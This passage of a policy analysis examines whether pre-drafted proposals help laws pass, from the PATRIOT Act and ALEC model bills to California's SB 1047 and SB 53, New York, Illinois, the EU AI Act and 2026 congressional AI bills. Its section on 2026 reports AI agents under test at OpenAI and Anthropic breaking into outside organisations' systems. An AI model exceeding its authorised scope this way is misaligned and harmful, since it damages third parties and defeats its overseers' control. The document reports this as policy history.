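The commission also prepared a proposal that failed. In 2020 it recommended a Bureau of Cyber Statistics to collect reliable figures on attacks, and a 2021 Senate bill would have created one. The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks had put cybersecurity near the top of the agenda, yet CSC 2.0 (2024), the project that took over the commission's work, was still asking the next administration to set up the bureau. The same people had prepared both proposals in the same year, so a difference in readiness is unlikely to explain why Congress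 passed only one. The petrol queues that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack were a much stronger argument for reporting attacks to the government than for creating a statistical agency.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The Justice Department had sent Congress a draft on 19 September, and much of the draft's surveillance section predated the attacks.

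One example is the roving wiretap, a court order that lets investigators keep listening when a suspect changes phones. Congress had allowed these in criminal cases since 1986, and the new act extended them to intelligence investigations. The act also included a version of the Clinton administration's 2000 proposal to make the rules on tracing phone calls clearly cover email and web traffic. Its long section on money laundering drew on bills that members of Congress had introduced in 2000 and 2001.

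Congress did change the Justice Department's draft, which would have let the attorney general detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge. The act instead required the government to charge them or begin deportation within seven days. Legislators also set several of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them.

gabsherm says earlier surveillance proposals became the "backbone" of the act, which is fair for that part of it. But a different law would not necessarily have passed without them. The Justice Department employed the lawyers who had been asking for these powers, and they could have amended a wiretap statute within days. Bush wanted a bill and so did nearly all of the Senate, which passed it by 98 votes to 1. Early drafting probably mattered most for money laundering. Those rules were technical, banks had fought them for years,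 and nobody could easily have worked them out from scratch in six weeks.

### The amendment on coolant gases

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, are used in fridges and air conditioners. They replaced gases that damaged the ozone layer, but they trap a lot of heat. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to phase them down by amending the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

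Chatham House, a London research institute, cites this as a success for "off-the-shelf" drafting. It says a complete American-led text was ready years before the politics allowed agreement, so governments could then act fairly quickly. The United States, Canada and Mexico did propose an amendment in 2009, but agreement took seven years, which isn't quick. The text was also still being worked on during that time. The three countries resubmitted revised versions, and delegates argued about it at one meeting after another. Chatham House also credits informal talks, held alongside the official ones, in which countries could explore ideas without committing themselves.

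The final amendment kept the plan to use the ozone treaty for HFCs, which do almost no harm to ozone, and the gradual reduction that ends with an 85% cut in rich countries. The main changes were for developing countries, which negotiators split into two groups. One group had to freeze its use of HFCs in 2024, while the other, which included India, Pakistan and several Gulf states, had until 2028. Some very hot countries also got a temporary exemption for certain equipment.

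This case is good evidence that softening up matters, but weak evidence that having a particular text does. Without the American draft, negotiators could have worked from another government's. Micronesia and Mauritius had made their own proposal earlier in 2009, and by 2015 India, the European Union and a group of island states had also put forward texts. The seven years of discussion would have been much harder to replace, because that was how governments learned what India needed and what the makers of air conditioners could manage.

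### Copied bills in state legislatures

In American states, researchers can trace prepared text through many laws rather than a handful of famous cases. Much of this research concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of businesses and mostly conservative state legislators that writes model bills for legislators to introduce in their states. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared ALEC's models with the wording of state legislation. He found that legislators relied on the models more where they had less time, staff and experience. Conservative politicians and states were also more likely to use them.

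In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), Jansa, Hansen and Gray measured how much of a law's wording each state took from states that had already passed a similar law. Legislatures with fewer resources copied more of the wording and did less to adapt it to their own needs.

Legislators use ready-made bills mostly because they lack time and staff. New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year, and Montana's legislature normally meets for at most 90 days every two years. Members with another job and no policy staff can't spend a month working out how to regulate payday lenders. A model bill from ALEC, or a law that has been in force for a few years in a neighboring state, saves them that work. ALEC also supplied research and expert witnesses to help legislators defend the bill.

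A prepared text should therefore make more difference in a small, part-time legislature than in Congress, which has its own drafting lawyers and research service. But copying shows only that legislators used a text. A conservative legislator who copies an ALEC bill to cut business taxes might have cut them anyway. The studies are better evidence that prepared text shapes the details of a law than that it causes a law to pass.

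Most copied bills also fail. In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found about 10,000 bills from the previous eight years copied largely from model legislation. Roughly 2,100 of them, or about 21%, had become law. By comparison, about 16% of the state gun bills that Luca and colleagues collected passed. The two figures cover different subjects and years, so they can't show that copying helps, but they suggest that a ready text gives a bill at most a modest advantage.

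### A law written after its crisis

Congress can also write a very large law with little advance drafting. Donald Trump declared the coronavirus a national emergency on 13 March 2020 and two weeks later signed the CARES Act, which cost about $2 trillion. It offered small firms $349 billion in loans that they wouldn't have to repay if they kept paying their workers, and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits.

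Congress worked fast partly because it could use existing systems. Banks already made government-backed loans to small firms, and the tax authorities had sent people nearly $100 billion in rebates in 2008, most of it in about ten weeks. A government that has recently done something similar may not need a bill drafted in advance.

The haste did cause problems. Some legislators wanted to replace a share of each worker's lost wages, but many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate it, so Congress chose a flat sum for everybody. As a result, many low-paid workers received more in benefits than they had earned at work. With a year's preparation, officials might have found a better formula or fixed the computers. Preparation could therefore have improved the law, though it would probably have passed either way.

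### Survivorship bias

People chose the four famous cases because a law or treaty had passed and an earlier proposal resembled it. The cases therefore have survivorship bias, since choosing them this way leaves out failures. Many studies of Kingdon's theory have the same weakness.

Studying only enacted laws can mislead. Suppose specialists fully draft 900 of the 1,000 proposals made over twenty years, and ten proposals become law, nine of which had drafts. Drafting made no difference, because 1% of the drafted proposals passed (9 of 900) and so did 1% of the others (1 of 100). But someone who studied only the ten laws would find that 90% began as ready-made proposals, and might conclude that drafting helped them pass.

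In the case studies, most of the enacted proposals were ready in advance. Somebody deciding whether to draft a bill needs to know whether ready proposals are enacted more often than others, which requires also counting the proposals that were not enacted.

The Solarium Commission is unusual because its successors publish such a count. In 2022, The Record reported on 116 recommendations, including later additions to the original list. After about two and a half years, 33 of them (28%) were fully implemented, 30 were close, 31 were on track, 20 had made limited progress and two faced serious barriers. gabsherm puts the figure at roughly 80% over five years, which is impressive if it is right. But the commission's trackers count some recommendations as nearly or partly implemented, so the percentage depends a lot on which categories one includes. Sara Friedman (2025), in *Solarium Commission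 finds slip in progress implementing key recommendations*, reported that progress went backwards in that year's assessment.

The think tank FDD (2025), which published the assessment, says that recommendations in its worst category are "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action". Chatham House describes draft treaties waiting in government offices around the world. Both treat these proposals as an asset, and they may be one. But none has been enacted so far, and a fair test of whether having a proposal ready changes what is enacted has to include them.

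### A fairer test

Counting failures would still leave a problem like the one in Mintrom's study of school choice. People tend to prepare ideas that they expect to pass or that powerful sponsors have asked for, and those ideas would be enacted more often than average even if drafting them in advance had no effect. A fair test has to compare proposals that had similar prospects before the window opened and differed only in how ready they were.

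The gun policy research suggests one way to test whether having a proposal ready changes what is enacted. Mass shootings happen at close to random times, so researchers could compare states where a full bill was already in circulation when a shooting occurred with politically similar states where it wasn't. They would have to record how ready each bill was before the shooting. Comparing what the laws contained would also help, since a prepared bill might improve a law that was going to pass anyway.

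A foundation could run a cleaner experiment by listing equally promising ideas, paying for full drafting and briefings on half of them, chosen by lot, and following them all for ten years. If ready proposals became law 20% of the time and the others 10%, researchers would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of forty ideas, twenty in each group, would probably miss it, even though doubling the success rate would easily justify the cost of drafting.

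## How far enacted AI laws grew out of earlier drafts

Nobody has run that kind of experiment on AI laws, but legislatures publish their drafts, so anyone can compare a failed bill with the laws that followed it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI since 2025, and all three resemble a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The European Union instead added its rules for these models to a bill it was already negotiating.

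### Federal AI policy before ChatGPT

American officials were writing about AI years before most voters had used it. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in all, that the federal government had collected on its website. He labelled the problems, solutions and focusing events mentioned in each paragraph.

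Ethics came up in 57 of the documents and innovation in 59. But nearly 96% of the focusing events and 84% of the indicators concerned the traditional themes of technology policy, such as economic growth, military rivalry and technical progress. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although the press had covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and crashes of self-driving cars. Most of the solutions were traditional too, such as more research money, better access to data and a larger skilled workforce.

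In Kingdon's terms, officials had noticed AI but hadn't defined it as a problem that called for restrictions on developers. Schiff's evidence comes mainly from the executive branch, so it doesn't show what legislators thought. He also did all the labelling himself, without a second reader to check it.

AI suddenly received far more political attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But the launch was an odd focusing event, because people saw what AI could do without seeing a particular harm that a law should prevent.

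### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. President Biden's executive order on AI had used the same computing threshold a few months earlier, so SB 1047 itself had a precedent.

Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to:

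- be able to shut a model down completely before starting to train it
- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted copy
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
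- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check whether large customers planned to train such a model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the computing threshold. If a violation caused injury or property damage, the state could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

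The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the follow-up bill, reproduces much of his veto message. Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't take into account whether a model was being used for something risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

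### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom then commissioned a report from an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They published it in June 2025, and its subjects included transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation of models.

Wiener already had another bill, SB 53, moving through the legislature. The version the Senate passed 37 to 0 protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers, two of the least controversial parts of SB 1047. On 8 July, three weeks after the experts reported, he added requirements for published safety plans and incident reports.

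The Assembly committee then strengthened the bill. According to its July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), it added annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. It also asked developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but didn't require them to have that ability.

Most of the September amendments made the bill less strict. The committee describes them as a response to opponents' concerns. They removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. A few changes made the bill stricter. For instance, they lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

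Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in an archive of AI laws, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, as SB 1047 did. But the law no longer sets a standard that the plan has to meet, so a developer can comply by following a weak plan.

Incident reporting also survived in a much narrower form. Suppose thieves copy a model that could help them attack power grids, but nobody has been hurt yet. SB 1047 would probably have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours, because it raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe.

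SB 53 did add some duties. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and the largest must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. Some companies use powerful models for months before releasing them, so officials could learn from these summaries about dangers that SB 1047's published documents might have left out.

### New York and Illinois

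New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The act was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It used SB 1047's thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing costs, required incident reports within 72 hours, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those sums are 10% and 30% of $100 million, so New York's drafters may have converted SB 1047's percentages into fixed amounts.

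Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026. They replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and let its financial regulator write further rules.

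Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. Its main addition is the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says this requirement begins in 2028 and has no equivalent in the other two states.

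| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with a duty of reasonable care | Yes, but the developer sets the standard | As in California | As in California |
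| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
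| Status in October 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The three laws could still lose much of their effect, because Congress can override state laws and has considered bills that would do so. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### Whether the failed bill worked as softening up

SB 1047 clearly led to SB 53. Wiener wrote both bills, and two of SB 53's three sponsoring organisations, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. Newsom commissioned the experts' report because he had vetoed SB 1047, and the findings at the start of SB 53 cite that report. Without SB 1047, the report would probably not have existed in June 2025, and Wiener would have had less to work from when he rewrote SB 53 in July.

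This looks a lot like softening up. The legislature had already passed SB 1047, so the governor was the one who most needed persuading.

But a simpler explanation is that industry accepted only the weaker provisions, and would have accepted them in 2024 too. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, wrote to the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed. It contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The legislature also stated in its findings that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. Such a rule requires little change from these companies and may help them, since it holds competitors to the same practices.

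Newsom probably signed SB 53 in large part because it was far less demanding than SB 1047, which he had vetoed. The reasons in his veto message explain his change of mind less well. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 does the same. It also applies its main duties only to companies with large revenues, even though his own experts had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

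Industry didn't get everything it wanted in SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked legislators to give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and to leave out special whistleblower rules for AI. They got neither, and still opposed the bill unless it was amended further.

Audit requirements are the best evidence that a strict provision became more acceptable over time. SB 1047 would have required audits, the Assembly added them to SB 53 and then removed them, and Illinois later enacted them. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. But the Illinois audits are less threatening than the ones in SB 1047. An Illinois auditor can check whether a company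 followed the law and its own plan, while an auditor under SB 1047 would also have assessed what the company did to meet its duty of reasonable care.

The two explanations are partly compatible, because softening up normally involves dropping what opponents won't accept. SB 1047 probably helped California act sooner and shaped the text of its law. But there is little sign that it made a shutdown duty, a release ban or liability for damages more acceptable, since none of the three states enacted them.

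New York also shows how a ready-made proposal can weaken a law. Its legislature had passed a stricter bill, but by December California had already enacted a milder law, SB 53, that Hochul could draw on. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul presented the final law as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. She might have demanded changes anyway, but without SB 53 she would have had to negotiate them one by one.

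### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act mostly regulated AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, while a spam filter faced almost no rules. This approach works badly for a model that can do both jobs and thousands of others, and the draft had no dedicated rules for such general-purpose models.

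Some governments and campaigners noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states, discussed a draft that largely exempted general-purpose systems. But its negotiating position a year later would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to these systems, with the details left to later legislation. The Council adopted this position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it must have done most of the work beforehand.

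ChatGPT made the act more consequential, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties for the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build their products. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that these developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, and for a few weeks the dispute threatened the entire act. Negotiators reached a deal in December.

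Under the final act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators can also consider other criteria, such as how many businesses use a model. These duties have applied since August 2025.

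The EU therefore had a bill under way but no agreed solution when ChatGPT drew attention to these models, and it still enacted rules for them. Kingdon thought an opportunity passes if no alternative is ready, but the bill kept the subject on the decision agenda for more than two years, whatever was in the news, and gave negotiators time to work out an alternative. They could also build on the draft's existing rules on testing and documentation for high-risk systems.

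Because the rules were written so late, the act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which experts finished only in July 2025, a year after the act became law and less than a month before the duties began. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes a political drawback as well. AI safety advocates mainly wanted the rules for general-purpose models, but to save the bill, they and a broad coalition ended up defending all of it, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked.

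SB 53 was also a bill in progress when Wiener added rules on frontier models to it. But he could take much of the substance from SB 1047 and the experts' report, and he needed three weeks. The Europeans needed about a year after ChatGPT, in addition to their earlier discussions. This comparison overstates the benefit of early drafting, because one state senator can amend his own bill much faster than 27 governments and a parliament can agree on a text. Still, a bill already in progress seems more useful to people who have a finished clause to add to it.

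The EU's rules may have helped California in turn. The Assembly committee says SB 53 drew on the AI Act as well as on SB 1047 and the experts' report. By the time Newsom signed it, the largest developers already faced similar duties in Europe, so complying in California would have cost them less than in 2024.

### Whether the window after ChatGPT opened too early

Leicht, a policy researcher, argued in December 2024 that the policy window that followed ChatGPT's release opened before AI's harms were concrete enough to sustain strict regulation. Advocates had to justify rules for models that didn't exist yet, so they described future dangers vividly. They usually noted the uncertainty, but politicians remembered the dangers better than the caveats. When early evidence suggested that AI was still of limited help in making biological weapons, advocates who had stressed that risk lost credibility.

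Regulating a future danger also burdens companies with paperwork immediately, while the benefits come later and the voters it might protect notice no improvement in the meantime. Leicht thought the fight over SB 1047 had made things worse by creating an organised opposition that would be quicker and more effective next time. He would have used the policy window to build up government bodies such as the British and American AI safety institutes, whose expertise would have more influence once the risks were clearer.

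Later events partly support him. Opponents didn't stop SB 53, but they secured large cuts to it within a few months. The state laws enacted since then mostly require disclosure, which is consistent with his doubt that early campaigning had brought comprehensive regulation any closer. His alternative has done less well. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 and later dropped "safety" from the American institute's name. If advocates had waited, California would probably not have had a vetoed bill, an experts' report or SB 53 for other states to copy.

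Leicht's argument also depends on how the dangers develop. If AI causes moderate harm before it causes severe harm, advocates will get a better window later, with more evidence and more public support. He acknowledges that some serious scholars expect sudden jumps with no such warning. He also acknowledges that if the first window was the only chance to act, advocates should arguably have pushed harder.

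## The AI incidents and US elections of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Leicht had thought that this kind of moderate harm might open a better policy window. Nobody died, but members of both parties spent the next two months promoting bills to prevent something worse. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By early December Congress still hadn't passed a binding law on frontier AI.

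### What Congress had before July

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 to set up a federal programme for assessing and monitoring AI systems. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was a 269-page discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Two more members from each party joined them in releasing it (Roll Call, 2026).

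The draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). For three years, it would also have overridden state laws on how developers build models. LawAI, a legal think tank, writes that Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the draft.

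The White House was the main obstacle. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described it as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. In its March framework for legislation, the White House preferred existing agencies to a new regulator, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Days before the House draft came out, President Trump signed an order asking, but not requiring, developers to submit new frontier models for government review.

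### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

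These disclosures opened an unpredictable problem window. They also met most of the conditions Birkland found important. The cause was clear, the culprits were well known, and groups that wanted regulation were already organised. The harm was modest, though. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that none of the year's incidents caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

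The incidents gave legislators an example where they had previously had only a forecast. In a letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could wreak havoc (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Two new House bills appeared on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure. Obernolte and Trahan took the safety rules out of their June draft and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the full draft would have had to go through up to eight committees. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it up, and in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the rest. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

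Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, said on 30 July that she and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, would advance an AI bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was the third senator in the talks.

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LaCasse relates that sources told the news site Semafor his resignation had largely motivated the Senate bill. But Klobuchar had announced the bill more than a month earlier, so he more likely made the senators hurry.

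### Nineteen days in September

OpenAI also wanted a law by then. On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and asked Congress to pass them before it adjourned. Lehane is the company's head of global affairs. The Senate talks then rose and fell within three weeks:

- **10 September.** Senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
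- **11 September.** They were disagreeing again about how far the bill should go, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026).
- **13 and 14 September.** House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The next day Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".
- **16 September.** Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window before the midterms "essentially shut".
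- **29 September.** Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said the two sides still had no agreement.

Also on 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's measures as largely voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

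Kingdon noticed that windows often close once officials think they have dealt with a problem, and the accord could have closed this one. Opponents of a law could say the companies had already agreed to audits. But the Senate talks had run into trouble before anyone signed the accord, and the campaign for legislation continued afterwards, so the accord probably had little effect by itself.

### What each proposal would do

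The six main proposals differ greatly in how finished they are.

| Proposal | Who drafted it | What it would require | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Safety plans, audits twice a year and incident reports, with some state laws overridden for three years | Full discussion draft on 4 June, later split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Safety plans, incident reports and checks by licensed outside organisations. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced on 23 July. Trahan was rewriting it in November |
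| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Developers must be able to shut their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown in certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced on 23 July |
| Anthropic's bill | Anthropic | Safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reports. The government would need a court order to block a model | Full discussion draft, leaked on 16 October. The company is rewriting part of it |
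| CLAIM Act | Trahan | Developers would be liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person | Discussion draft, public by mid-November |
| Cantwell's framework | Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat | Enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and incident reports | Six principles rather than a bill, public by mid-November |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Congress already had the Great American AI Act and the older Hawley–Blumenthal bill to work from. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were also available before the Senate talks became news in September. Anthropic's text came out too late for those talks but in time for the new Congress.

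The bill with the most powerful sponsors was the least finished. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar hadn't introduced text by the time their talks stalled. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that they were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test products. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. The senators hadn't settled what part courts would play in blocking a model.

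The shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 never became law, but after the summer incidents a Democrat and a Republican were promoting a similar one in Congress. A milder version from John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, would leave the shutdown switch under the companies' control. He planned to ask the Senate in September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block.

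### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had also been preparing. In June it published a policy paper, the Advanced AI Framework, and urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported. By October its representatives were showing legislators a complete bill.

Under that bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

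*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Anthropic's bill would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim credits Anthropic with better provisions on company security and on failures to contain a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI also thought Anthropic's bill was weaker, but still "pretty reasonable".

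After several days of criticism, Anthropic admitted that its language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The FRONTIER Act seems to have helped its supporters even though it hadn't reached a vote. Without a stronger bipartisan bill to compare with Anthropic's proposal, critics would have found it harder to argue that the company was asking for too little.

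### Why no law followed the incidents

Congress had a published draft five weeks before the break-in, so a lack of text explains little of what followed. Senators who wanted a bill quickly could have started from that draft, but they chose to negotiate their own terms.

Disagreement explains more, since the Senate negotiators were still debating two central questions: who could block a model and which state laws would survive. Developers disagreed as well. According to Newsquawk (2026), citing the news site Punchbowl, the three senators were close to a deal when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. That account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, as does much of what is known about the talks.

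Cruz's committee could act on AI when its members agreed. That summer it approved, by voice vote, three bills on children's use of AI, covering chatbots, privacy and toys, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Parents' groups had campaigned for such rules, and the bills didn't address whether a cabinet secretary should be able to halt the work of a company like OpenAI.

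Trump's opposition would probably have stopped a strong bill anyway. On 14 September he said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign new rules. Senators then had less reason to compromise, since they might upset their allies and get no law in return. Johnson also opposed quick action, and he controlled what reached the House floor.

Johnson also had partial control of the calendar. The House was in recess from the end of the week of 14 September until after the election, and 107 Democrats asked him to cancel the recess, as Saxena reports. Congress can pass a major law close to an election if its leaders want to, as it did with the bank rescue a month before the 2008 election.

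Legislation therefore faced at least two obstacles, either of which was enough to block it. The senators had no agreed bill, and if they had produced one, the House and the president would probably have stopped it. A single case can't show which obstacle mattered more, but a better-drafted bill would not have removed either.

Congress's return in November was a rough test of the calendar explanation. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act that month and a floor vote in December, but on 4 December AP still found no clear consensus on which core ideas might become law. This is weak evidence against the calendar explanation, because Democrats were about to take over both chambers and had good reason to wait for January.

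### The November midterms

The election on 3 November opened a political window. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), as of 1 December the Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Three House seats were still undecided.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans. Both claims can be true, since a voter can have several major concerns.

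The poll question also combines two subjects. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which people often oppose because of electricity bills and water use. As in any political window, the winners will decide what the result meant. A legislator could reasonably conclude that voters want cheaper electricity, and then do nothing about audits of frontier models.

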